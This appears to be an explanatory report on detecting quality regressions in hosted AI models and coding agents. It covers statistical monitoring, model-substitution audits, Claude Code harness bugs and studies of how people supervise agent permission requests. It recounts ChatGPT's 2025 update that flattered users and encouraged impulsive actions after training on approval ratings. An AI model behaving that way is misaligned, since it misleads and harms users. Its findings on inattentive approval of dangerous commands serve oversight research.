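A fault is much harder to detect when it affects only some requests. Anthropic didn't publish how much worse the misrouted answers were, so this example assumes that misrouting lowered their pass rate by 20 percentage points, from 80 to 60 per cent. If 0.8 per cent of requests are misrouted, the overall pass rate falls to 79.84 per cent, and detecting that drop takes about 980,000 runs per version. If 16 per cent are misrouted, it falls to 76.8 per cent, which takes only about 2,600 runs to detect. On these assumptions, no practical benchmark of Sonnet 4's average quality would have caught the routing error in its first three weeks.

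### Splitting the results by server

The same fault is easy to find if the team knows which server handled each request. Requests sent to the wrong servers pass 60 per cent of the time and the rest pass 80 per cent, a gap that takes only about 80 runs in each group to detect. If the team samples normal traffic, it will need about 10,000 requests to collect 80 misrouted ones, but that is still a hundredth of the number needed to detect the change in the average pass rate.

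Splitting adds comparisons, and each one is another chance of a false alarm. A team that compares 20 groups at the 5 per cent level has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm if the comparisons are independent. It can compensate by dividing the 5 per cent among the groups, which raises the number of runs needed in each group from about 80 to about 150, still far fewer than 980,000.

The split also has to use live traffic. Before the error, Anthropic had little reason to test short requests on servers intended for long ones, because short requests weren't supposed to go there. The company has since said that it will run quality tests continuously on its production systems to catch such errors. A customer can't see individual servers, but one that reaches Claude both directly and through Bedrock can compare the two. It can also compare sessions, since sticky routing would make a few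 of them very bad.

### The trouble with checking every day

The formula assumes that the team picks a number of runs, completes them and looks at the result once, but a team watching for faults looks repeatedly. If it runs a fresh test every day at the 5 per cent level, it has a 79 per cent chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days. Testing the running total of results each day instead lowers this risk, but it still reaches about 25 per cent by the twentieth look. A stricter level for each test would fix this, but for 30 daily tests it would roughly double the number of runs each test needs.

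It also wastes information, because a test that starts afresh every day ignores yesterday's near miss. Sequential methods carry the evidence forward. A simple one is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. In the shop's weekly review of 200 refund decisions, staff expect four errors at the tolerated rate and eight if the rate doubles. The shop picks a number between the two, say six, and keeps a running total:

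new total = old total + this week's errors − 6, or zero if that is negative

The shop raises the alarm when the total reaches a threshold, such as five. If staff find 5, 7, 8, 5 and 9 errors in five successive weeks, the total goes from 0 to 1, 3, 2 and then 5, and the alarm goes off in the fifth week, even though no single week stood out. The shop resets negative totals to zero because otherwise a good spring would offset the errors of a bad summer, and the shop would be slow to notice them.

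The threshold sets the balance between false alarms and delay. The table gives the average number of weeks before an alarm under four rules, if the total starts at zero and errors occur independently. A longer wait is better at an error rate of 2 per cent, where every alarm is false, and a shorter wait is better at the higher rates.

| Alarm rule | 2% errors | 3% errors | 4% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
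| 7 errors in one week | 9 weeks | 2.5 weeks | 1.4 weeks |
| 10 errors in one week | 134 weeks | 12 weeks | 3.6 weeks |
| Running total of 3 | 40 weeks | 5 weeks | 2.1 weeks |
| Running total of 5 | 189 weeks | 9.5 weeks | 3.1 weeks |

A running total of five is better than waiting for ten errors in one week at all three error rates, though not by a huge margin. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, advise choosing a method based on the consequences of false alarms and late detection.

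CUSUM will eventually give a false alarm, however high the threshold. Anytime-valid tests limit the chance of ever giving one. Such a test works like a bet that something has changed. The stake starts at 1, and each check multiplies it by an amount that averages no more than 1 if nothing has changed. If the test raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20, the chance of it ever giving a false alarm is at most one in 20, however many checks are made. But the stake can shrink during a long period without change, and the test then takes longer to detect a real change.

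Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, apply this idea to live models. Their system sends a model 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts, compares the answers with an earlier baseline, and adds the result to the accumulated evidence. They tested it by secretly changing a model they hosted. It caught a switch to another model family, a version upgrade, new serving software and reduced numerical precision at the next check after each change. A small cut in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 checks to detect. Every check uses the same baseline, so an unusual baseline would distort all the comparisons.

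### How customers began testing for changes

Anthropic says that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Customers can't inspect the servers to confirm this, but they can test the answers. In an early and much-quoted test of this kind, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same questions, including whether a given number was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's accuracy on 500 numbers fell from 97.6 per cent to 2.4 per cent.

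All 500 numbers in the original test were prime. A reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, repeated the test with 500 composite numbers and concluded that both versions were mostly guessing. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", so a change in the model's usual answer had looked like a large loss of ability. Chen and colleagues later used 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent. But their composites were easier to identify, because they drew them at random and most had a small factor, while the reply had excluded any with a factor below 30.

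The dispute matters less to a company that has built a product on the model because, according to the reply itself, a change in behaviour can break an application even if the underlying ability is intact. In the same study, the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent. The reply's explanation is that extra text around the code caused the fall, and that nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct. That extra text would still have broken a program that required plain code.

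### Is it still the same model?

OpenAI had labelled the March and June versions as different. A customer may also want to know whether a provider has changed a model without saying so, for example by storing its numbers less precisely to save money (quantization). *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) checks for this by comparing the provider's answers with those from a trusted copy of the model, or from the same provider at an earlier date.

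Their test uses 20 to 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt from each source. It compares answers to the same prompt position by position and counts the positions that match. If both sources run the same model, an answer should match those from the other source about as often as it matches others from its own. The tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and repeat the count to see how large a difference chance can produce. The test reports a change if the real difference is larger than nearly all the differences found after shuffling.

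In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against changes such as quantization and hidden watermarks, but it was weak at detecting a mild reduction to 16-bit precision. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's released model. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

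A difference in the answers doesn't necessarily mean the model has got worse. On a set of programming problems, the size of the difference was only moderately related to the gap in accuracy, so the shop should treat an alarm from such a test as a reason to rerun its refund tickets. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to unofficial resellers of well-known models, warns that the test covers only the sampled answers and that a pass shouldn't be taken to certify honest service.

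At a dollar per audit, checking many services every hour is expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) describe a cheaper test in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They send a model the prompt "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between requests, so they compare averages. They estimate that hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for model equality testing. They followed 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. No provider they contacted confirmed a change. Two declined to give details, and two didn't answer.

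Only 23 per cent of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, reveal these probabilities. For the rest, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, search for prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. At the lowest temperature, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts it varies between the two. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that only one of them appears. Over 23 days, the method found eight lasting changes among 53 services. For one of these, the provider's public changelog confirmed that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

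This daily check uses only 15 requests, which is suitable for detecting a change that affects everyone. In the first weeks of Anthropic's routing error, 0.8 per cent of requests were misrouted. If requests were misrouted independently at that rate, none of the 15 would reach the bad servers in 89 per cent of checks.

### Agents, hidden prompts and partial substitution

Sensitive tests can also raise false alarms, because many providers add their own instructions to a customer's request, which changes the wording of the answers even when the model is the same. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead tests which tool a model picks when several would do the job equally well, such as three calendar tools with different names. Each model's choices follow a stable pattern. With 20 scenarios and 50 tries at each, the test told apart all 630 pairs of models. When Wang and colleagues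 added system prompts to five unchanged models, the test wrongly reported a different model in one of 15 trials, compared with ten of 15 for model equality testing. Fifteen trials are too few for a precise error rate, but the gap is large. Which test is better depends on what the customer wants to know. To catch a reseller passing off a cheaper model, the shop needs a test that hidden prompts don't affect, but to check whether its agent is still running under the same conditions, it needs one that detects them.

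The tool test can fail when the provider uses the cheap model for only some requests. In tests on two pairs of OpenAI models, it missed the substitution once the genuine model handled 40 per cent of requests in one pair and 50 per cent in the other. As with the routing error, averaging mixes a few bad answers with many good ones. Counting individual answers that the genuine model would hardly ever give works much better. If a fault affects 0.8 per cent of requests and puts a stray Thai or Chinese character in half of the affected answers, about 750 requests in English give a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one such answer. Halving the affected share doubles the number of requests needed for counting but quadruples the number needed for averaging. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, derive the same rule for substituted models, provided that the substitute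 gives such telltale answers often enough. For pairs of models that their test could tell apart well, it detected the substitution 85 per cent of the time on average when 30 per cent of requests went to another model.

*API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for cases where a smaller share of requests goes to a substitute model. The test uses a copy of the genuine model to measure how unlikely each answer is, adjusts for differences in settings that affect all the answers, and counts the answers that remain extremely unlikely. With 200 requests, of which 10 per cent went to a substitute, it detected at least 69 per cent of cases in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. Model equality testing, when adjusted to allow for the same legitimate differences between providers, detected none in the combinations where the two were compared. In one combination,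 where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, *API-TAIL* detected no cases even with 400 requests.

Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, so its customers can't run a copy to measure surprise. But they can keep a running count of each obvious sign of trouble in their agent's traces, such as characters from the wrong alphabet, code that doesn't parse and tool calls with missing fields.

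## Updates that made assistants worse: Claude Code in 2026 and ChatGPT in 2025

In the spring of 2026, Claude Code users again complained of a decline in quality, but this time Anthropic's servers were working properly and its models hadn't changed. The company had made three changes to the harness, all of which had gone through its tests. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic's postmortem from 23 April 2026, explains them. The changes also affected Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents, but not customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API.

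### Three changes to the harness

Claude reasons in text before it acts, and an effort setting controls how much. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default from high to medium because the model sometimes reasoned for so long at high effort that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had given slightly lower quality and much shorter waits on most tasks. A message in the program explained the change, and Anthropic later made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default. Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April after users complained. It had known about the loss of quality from its tests but misjudged how much users would mind. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* nonetheless counts this among the problems that the tests failed to catch.

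Anthropic introduced the deletion bug on 26 March. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that it can see why it made each edit. Anthropic also keeps a temporary copy of a recent conversation, called a cache, which makes the next request cheaper. When a user returned after more than an hour, the cache had expired and the servers had to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic decided to shorten these conversations by deleting the old reasoning once, but a bug made Claude Code delete it at every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block. Claude continued working but lost track of why it had chosen its approach, so it repeated itself and made odd tool choices. The deletions also made later requests miss the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users ran out of their usage allowance early. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

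The bug had got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a test with a fresh session would not trigger it. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning also hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week. The refund shop could catch this kind of fault with a test in which the customer returns to the conversation after two hours.

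The length limit was a short addition to the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so on 16 April Anthropic told Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss in performance. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a wider set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did (a method called ablation). One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. A drop on one evaluation out of many could be chance, but that is less likely when two models drop on the same one. Detecting a drop this small can take thousands of runs, so the earlier tests could easily have missed it.

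Each change affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. The lower effort and the deletion bug overlapped for 12 days. None of the three was active between 10 and 16 April, so they can't explain a bad session from that week.

Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the exact version that customers get, to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it edits the system prompt, and to put any change that might lower quality through a waiting period and a gradual release. These remedies best address the problem with the length limit. They might not have exposed the deletion bug, which staff missed even when testing the public version. They wouldn't necessarily have stopped the change in effort either, since Anthropic knew about the loss in quality and accepted it.

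Harness updates cause problems in other agents too. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept the model fixed and ran 35 successive releases of the coding agent Qwen Code on 50 bug-fixing tasks. The share of tasks solved didn't improve significantly, but later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls. Every code change that the researchers linked to a decline had passed the project's automated checks. Declines most often accompanied changes to the part that communicates with the model or the part that manages context, which is where Anthropic's deletion bug was. Fifty tasks are too few to show a small difference in success between two releases, but the increase in tokens and tool calls is easier to detect because each run gives a count rather than just a pass or fail.

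### A user's record of the decline

Three weeks before the postmortem, Stella Laurenzo of the chip company AMD publicly complained that Claude Code had become unusable for complex engineering (vibecodehq, *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*). The data analysis, Ben Vanik's *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), covers 6,852 session files from four software projects between 30 January and 1 April, with 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning. Claude wrote the report from the logs.

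Its main measure is simple to compute:

read-to-edit ratio = number of file reads ÷ number of file edits

A careful programmer reads a file before changing it, and usually reads the files that depend on it too. The number of files an agent reads per edit therefore gives a rough idea of how much it investigates before acting, and a program can calculate this without judging the quality of the code. Claude read 6.6 files per edit between 30 January and 12 February, and 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. Between the same two periods, the share of edits to files that Claude hadn't recently read rose from 6.2 to 33.7 per cent, and Vanik's interruptions rose from 0.9 to 5.9 per thousand tool calls.

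Vanik inferred that Claude was reasoning less. This was hard to check because Claude Code had started omitting the reasoning text from its logs on 5 March, and by 12 March all of it was missing. But each block of reasoning still had a coded field called a signature. In 7,146 blocks that had both the text and a signature, the lengths of the two had a correlation of 0.971. From the signatures, Vanik estimated that a typical block had shrunk from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 by the end of the month. He concluded that the shorter reasoning had caused the decline and that hiding the text had kept users from noticing.

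Some of the report's other figures are unreliable. Vanik wrote a program that detects phrases such as "should I continue?" and forces Claude to keep working. According to the report, it fired 173 times between 8 and 25 March and never before, although the daily counts add up to 176. Vanik built the program in response to the bad behaviour, so the zero before 8 March may only mean that it didn't exist yet. Searching the February logs for the same phrases would have been a fairer comparison. The report also describes an eightyfold rise in requests to the model from February to March, but its February figures show 5,608 user prompts and only 1,498 requests. Every prompt needs at least one request, so the February logs must be incomplete.

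### Comparing the dates

Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on 6 April that hiding the reasoning changed only the display, not how much Claude reasoned, and that users could turn reasoning summaries back on. He pointed to two other changes. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic had introduced adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason at each turn. It had then lowered the default effort, which Cherny dated to 3 March, a day earlier than the postmortem does.

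Vanik's own estimates support what Cherny said about the display. The typical reasoning block was about 560 characters long in the first five days of March, before Claude Code hid much of the text, and about 600 after it hid all of the text. If the signatures remained a good guide to length, hiding the reasoning didn't shorten it.

The table sets Vanik's weekly ratios beside the dates that Anthropic and Cherny gave.

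| Week beginning | Reads per edit | Changes that week |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 | Logs begin on 30 January |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Adaptive thinking, 9 February |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Lower effort, 4 March; hiding of reasoning begins, 5 March |
| 9 March | 2.2 | All reasoning hidden by 12 March |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Deletion bug, 26 March |
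| 30 March | 1.6 | Logs end on 1 April |

Most of the decline came before any of the three changes in Anthropic's postmortem. Lower effort could account for some of the further decline in March. The logs cover only the first week of the deletion bug and end before the length limit took effect, so they can't be used to confirm or refute Anthropic's account of either.

Adaptive thinking fits the February dates better, and for a while Cherny suspected it too. He read five sessions from another user who had been using high effort throughout. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented details, such as a version number, while its answers on turns with long reasoning were correct. At Cherny's suggestion, the user switched adaptive thinking off, but soon reported similar failures. *Thinking Depth Regression* (agent-hypervisor-ai, 2026) points out that the postmortem doesn't list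 adaptive thinking as a cause. The deletion bug was still active when Cherny examined the sessions, so it may have contributed to the failures.

Vanik's work had also changed. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project. In March he at times ran ten or more across ten projects, and some of the agents were delegating work to others. Such input drift can lower the ratio even if Claude handles each kind of task as it did before. Suppose it reads ten files per edit when tracking down a bug and 1.5 when making routine changes. If bug-hunting falls from half of all edits to a tenth, the overall ratio falls from 5.75 to 2.35.

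The baseline was also small and mixed. The report's percentages imply about 1,200 edits in the good period and about 15,000 between 8 and 23 March. Most of the January logs were lost, and the good period began before Opus 4.6 came out, so it probably includes work by an older model. Separating these explanations would require repeating the same tasks while changing one thing at a time, such as the effort setting. Anthropic did this with the lines of its system prompt.

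Dates are more useful for ruling out a cause. Another user analysed 119,866 requests and found that from about 6 March most cached material expired after five minutes instead of an hour. After the postmortem, agent-hypervisor-ai attributed the resulting cache misses to the deletion bug. But Anthropic introduced that bug on 26 March, nearly three weeks after the expiry times changed, so it can't have caused that change.

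### Building a baseline from traces

The refund shop can learn from these problems by starting to keep records before it needs a baseline. For each ticket, it should record the request type, the tool calls in order, the decision, the final state of the payment ledger, the cost and any correction by staff. It can then count how often the agent checks identity before paying and how many times it consults the policy per decision, which is roughly equivalent to the read-to-edit ratio. Measures based on tool calls are safer than measures based on reasoning text, because a provider can hide the text at any time. The shop should calculate each measure separately for each type of request, such as damaged goods or late returns, so that it compares similar tickets. It should also keep the traces themselves, as far as privacy rules allow, so that it can apply a measure invented in June to traces from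 January.

An average can hide a lot of change, so the shop also needs the result for every test ticket. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) shows how much can go unnoticed, though its evidence comes from models that judge videos rather than from agents. The model and the 506 tests stayed the same while the harness changed. A rule that accepts any revision that doesn't lower accuracy would have accepted two revisions, one that changed the outcome label on 11 tests and another that changed it on 214.

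Each trace should also record the model, harness version, tools, policy and settings, such as effort, that produced it. According to InfoQ, users on Reddit reported that Claude Code was handing tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that they could see this only in detailed logs. The record should therefore name the model used for each step. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes storing a hash, a short code computed from the system prompt's text that changes if anyone edits the prompt. The system compares the stored hash with the current one at every run and suspends the agent if they differ. This would catch an unrecorded edit to the shop's own prompt, but not a change the model's provider makes on its own servers.

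The tests need version numbers too. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan and Zhou (2026) audited the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, found problems in about 30 per cent of it, and released a repaired version. They also found that a longer time limit eliminated a 20-percentage-point gap between two harnesses running GPT 5.4. A team that repairs its tests or changes a time limit has to rerun the old agent before comparing it with the new one.

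A baseline is useful only if it records acceptable behaviour. Narayanan and Nagaraj require the sample to cover the agent's normal tasks and edge cases, and want people to review at least a tenth of it. They ask for at least 500 traces for the riskiest agents and 50 for the least risky. When the provider releases a new model version, the old baseline becomes invalid and the agent stops work until it passes its tests again. That is strict, and a shop might prefer to have staff approve refunds in the meantime.

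Several measures can be combined into one distance from the baseline. *AgentAssay* (2026) turns each trace into a list of numbers describing its tool use, structure and output, and compares the old and new averages:

distance² = (μ_b − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ_b − μ_c)

μ_b and μ_c are the lists of average measures for the baseline and the new version, and Σ describes how much the measures vary between runs and how much they vary together. For a single measure, the formula is the difference divided by the standard deviation, squared. If the refund agent averages six tool calls per ticket with a standard deviation of 2, and a new version averages seven, the result is 0.25. If policy lookups fall from 2.0 to 1.5 with a standard deviation of only 0.2, the result is 6.25. The smaller change counts for 25 times as much because the number of lookups normally hardly varies.

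The alarm threshold has to reflect the sizes of the samples. A shop might compare 500 baseline traces with the latest 100. Narayanan and Nagaraj's solution is to draw random samples of 500 and 100 from the baseline many times, and set the threshold at the distance that only 5 per cent of the pairs exceed. Comparing two halves of the baseline instead would set the threshold too low, because the random variation between halves is proportional to 1/250 + 1/250, or 0.008, while in the real comparison it is proportional to 1/500 + 1/100, or 0.012. In their simulation, this mistake made unchanged agents exceed the threshold about 90 per cent of the time, when it was meant to give 5 per cent false alarms.

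### Harmful shifts and changes of style

A large distance from the baseline means the agent behaves differently, which may be an improvement. A coding agent that reads fewer files might be guessing, or it might have found a quicker way to search. The shop can rerun saved tickets with the old and new versions and have staff judge each pair of results without knowing which version produced which. If the new version makes equally good decisions with fewer lookups, the shop can accept the change and record a new baseline.

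Some changes don't need that comparison. If the agent starts paying customers before checking their identity, the shop should restrict it at once, even if every payment so far has gone to the right person. Shorter replies are probably harmless, provided customers still get the reason for a refusal. But Anthropic's length limit also seemed purely stylistic, and it lowered coding quality. Even a prompt change meant only to shorten replies therefore needs a test of the agent's whole task.

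Narayanan and Nagaraj propose a graduated response. When the distance first exceeds the threshold, a person reads a sample of recent traces while the agent keeps working. The system suspends the agent if the distance passes one and a half times the threshold, or if it stays above the threshold for more than a set number of days. This avoids stopping an agent over every false alarm. However, the size of a shift is a poor guide to its seriousness. A few skipped identity checks might move the average far less than a new tone would, so this is another reason to count broken rules separately.

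### ChatGPT's flattering update

In April 2025, the change in ChatGPT's style was itself the harm. OpenAI began releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT was working as a chatbot, not an agent, but the mistakes in the release process could happen with either. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes them in detail.

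OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes responses with higher reward scores more likely. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes rate an agreeable answer above a better one. Each change in the update had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

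Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations and an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Both looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none specifically reported flattery, and OpenAI had no release test for it. OpenAI went with the test results over the testers' concerns and released the update.

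The good A/B result was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, and OpenAI had trained the updated model on the same kind of rating. A model trained to win approval will probably do well in a test that measures approval, whether or not its advice is good. The refund shop would make the same mistake if it adjusted its agent to raise customer satisfaction and then used satisfaction scores to check the result, since customers are likely to be pleased by refunds they aren't entitled to.

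By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. Rolling back worked because OpenAI's own update had caused the problem and the old model was still available.

The company then decided that behaviour problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality could block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It began adding tests for flattery to its release process, gave more weight to expert testers and planned a trial phase for volunteers. It also promised to announce even subtle updates. But testers' vague feeling that something is off will sometimes be wrong. A reasonable compromise is to delay the release until somebody has turned the feeling into a specific question and tested it. Here, the question could have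 been whether the new model agreed with false or reckless statements more often than the old one.

In April 2025, users rated a ChatGPT update favourably, but experts had doubts about it. A year later, Claude Code's users complained while Anthropic's evaluations looked fine. Neither the ratings nor the evaluations were reliable enough to justify dismissing the other evidence, so a disagreement between such sources is a reason to investigate.

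### Do agents drift on their own?

Anthropic and OpenAI had both changed their assistants. Some researchers argue that agents also get worse gradually during long use, even if nobody changes anything. This is plausible because an agent's earlier messages and stored notes become part of its later input, so a small mistake can affect many later decisions.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) is the source of a widely repeated claim that drift cuts agents' task success by 42 per cent, from 87.3 to 50.6 per cent. Rath got these numbers by simulating 847 workflows in which several agents cooperate, and the simulation's parameters also determined which answers counted as correct. The paper's list of limitations refers to data from financial services and to observation windows of up to 18 months, but its methods section describes simulated workflows covering equivalent periods. The results show what would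 happen if agents drifted as the simulation assumes, but they aren't evidence that real agents drift this way.

Rath measures drift with a stability index, a weighted average of 12 scores, including ones for the wording of outputs, the choice and order of tools, and how often people intervene. The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline, and an alarm goes off when the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions. Tool order has a weight of only about 0.08, so if the refund agent's tool order became completely unstable while every other score stayed perfect, the index would be about 0.92 and no alarm would go off. Rath also reports that people intervened about three times as often in drifting systems, but part of that difference follows from the definition of drift, which counts interventions as one of its scores.

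In its trial, Narayanan and Nagaraj's detector flagged all seven agents that had drifted and none of the ten that hadn't. Instead of running a language model, the researchers generated random vectors to stand in for the agents' reasoning and shifted seven sets by a fixed amount, which put them between 3.3 and 8.3 times over the threshold. The trial shows that the calculation works on large shifts, but not how often real agents drift or whether the detector would catch a slight but harmful change. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) tests another detector on 100 hand-written prompts and leaves a long-term study of real users to future work.

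*ContextEcho* (2026) comes closer to real use, with 57 coding sessions collected from 29 donors. It reports that models from ten organisations lost some of their usual assistant manner after a long session. Compressing the conversation didn't reliably restore it, but one short exchange reminding the model of its role did. In ordinary chat, the drifted models also broke formatting rules and wrote too much, which could disrupt a program that depends on their output. However, the main comparison uses a single session, with two more as a check, and the size of the effect depends on which model does the grading. The study measures manner, so it doesn't estimate how much task success falls.

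*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) tests leading live models every day on about 100 short tasks, for less than $50 a run. In the second half of August 2026, the scores moved enough from day to day to change the ranking. Some movement is inevitable with so few tasks. If the results were independent, the score of a model with an 80 per cent success rate would typically vary by about four points through luck alone. An earlier trial, from 20 to 28 July, suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol had got worse within days, and on 29 July OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release. The announcement makes a real decline more plausible, but nine days of data can't establish it.

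The evidence is stronger for sudden changes by providers than for gradual drift. In hourly checks that Chauvin and colleagues ran on commercial models, services from the provider Fireworks averaged 2.2 suspected changes a year, and those from Chutes averaged 0.8. At either rate, a shop that uses the same service for a year is more likely than not to see at least one suspected change.

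## People supervising Claude Code, and the automatic check on its actions

Claude Code can delete files, publish code and change live systems, so Anthropic originally made it ask the user's permission before it edited a file or ran most commands. How people answer these requests, and whether they switch them off, shows how much they trust the agent but much less about whether it deserves that trust. Since August 2026, a growing share of sessions have started with a second AI model answering the requests instead of the user, and a company that relies on that model has to assess it too.

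### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from Claude Code and from agents that customers built on Anthropic's API. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the conversations, so Claude classified them and the researchers worked with the totals. The Claude Code data shows supervision more clearly because Anthropic can follow whole sessions there, while on the API it can analyse only individual tool calls.

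People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

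The figures don't establish that experienced users supervise more. Someone who approves each step can stop Claude by refusing a permission request, so they have less need to interrupt. Anthropic later reported that users refuse 3 per cent of these requests. If a turn includes five requests, a user who refuses at that rate will refuse at least one request in 14 per cent of turns. If that user then switches the requests off and interrupts 9 per cent of turns, they are intervening less than before. The Decoder also read the study more sceptically, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

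The most experienced users are also an unusual group. The comparison includes only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. These users may have been more willing to automate from the start.

The median turn length stayed at about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January. It then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it. A long turn isn't necessarily unattended, and a faster model can do the same work in less time.

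### Who the users are and what they ask for

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude could infer the user's occupation in about 70 per cent of sessions. Software and data jobs were the largest group, followed by business and finance, the arts and media, management, and science. Outside software, the fastest-growing groups were management, sales and law.

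Over seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent. Operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14 to 21 per cent, and writing and data analysis together rose from about 10 to 20 per cent. The average session's value, estimated from what freelancers charge for similar jobs, rose by 27 per cent. This input drift alone could change an overall approval or interruption rate. The growth in operating software matters most for supervision, because a mistake there can immediately affect a live system.

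Users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. In about 2 per cent of sessions, the average prompt set off more than 100 actions, which is too many for anyone to approve attentively. Experts' prompts typically set off about 12 actions and novices' about five. Between 28 and 33 per cent of sessions by people with at least intermediate expertise ended in success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 15 per cent of novices' sessions. The people who delegate most per prompt therefore seem to be the best able to judge the result. But Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, which may exaggerate the link, and Anthropic couldn't observe whether anyone used the code afterwards.

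### Confidence or inattention?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93 per cent of permission requests. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 per cent by August. Users may approve nearly everything because they have learned that Claude is nearly always right, or because they have stopped reading. The approval rate fits both explanations, since even a perfectly careful person would approve 99 per cent of requests if 99 per cent were harmless. Telling the two apart requires knowing how often users approve harmful requests.

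Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary permission request with the text of a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

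The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than people working on their own code. The decline over a session could also partly reflect differences between people who had long sessions and those who had short ones. Still, the result makes inattention the better explanation for how people answer individual requests. It also shows that approval is weak evidence that a request is safe. If one request in a hundred is dangerous, and people approve 97 per cent of safe requests and 86.4 per cent of dangerous ones, as the testers did, then 0.89 per cent of approved requests are dangerous, barely lower than the 1 per cent of all requests.

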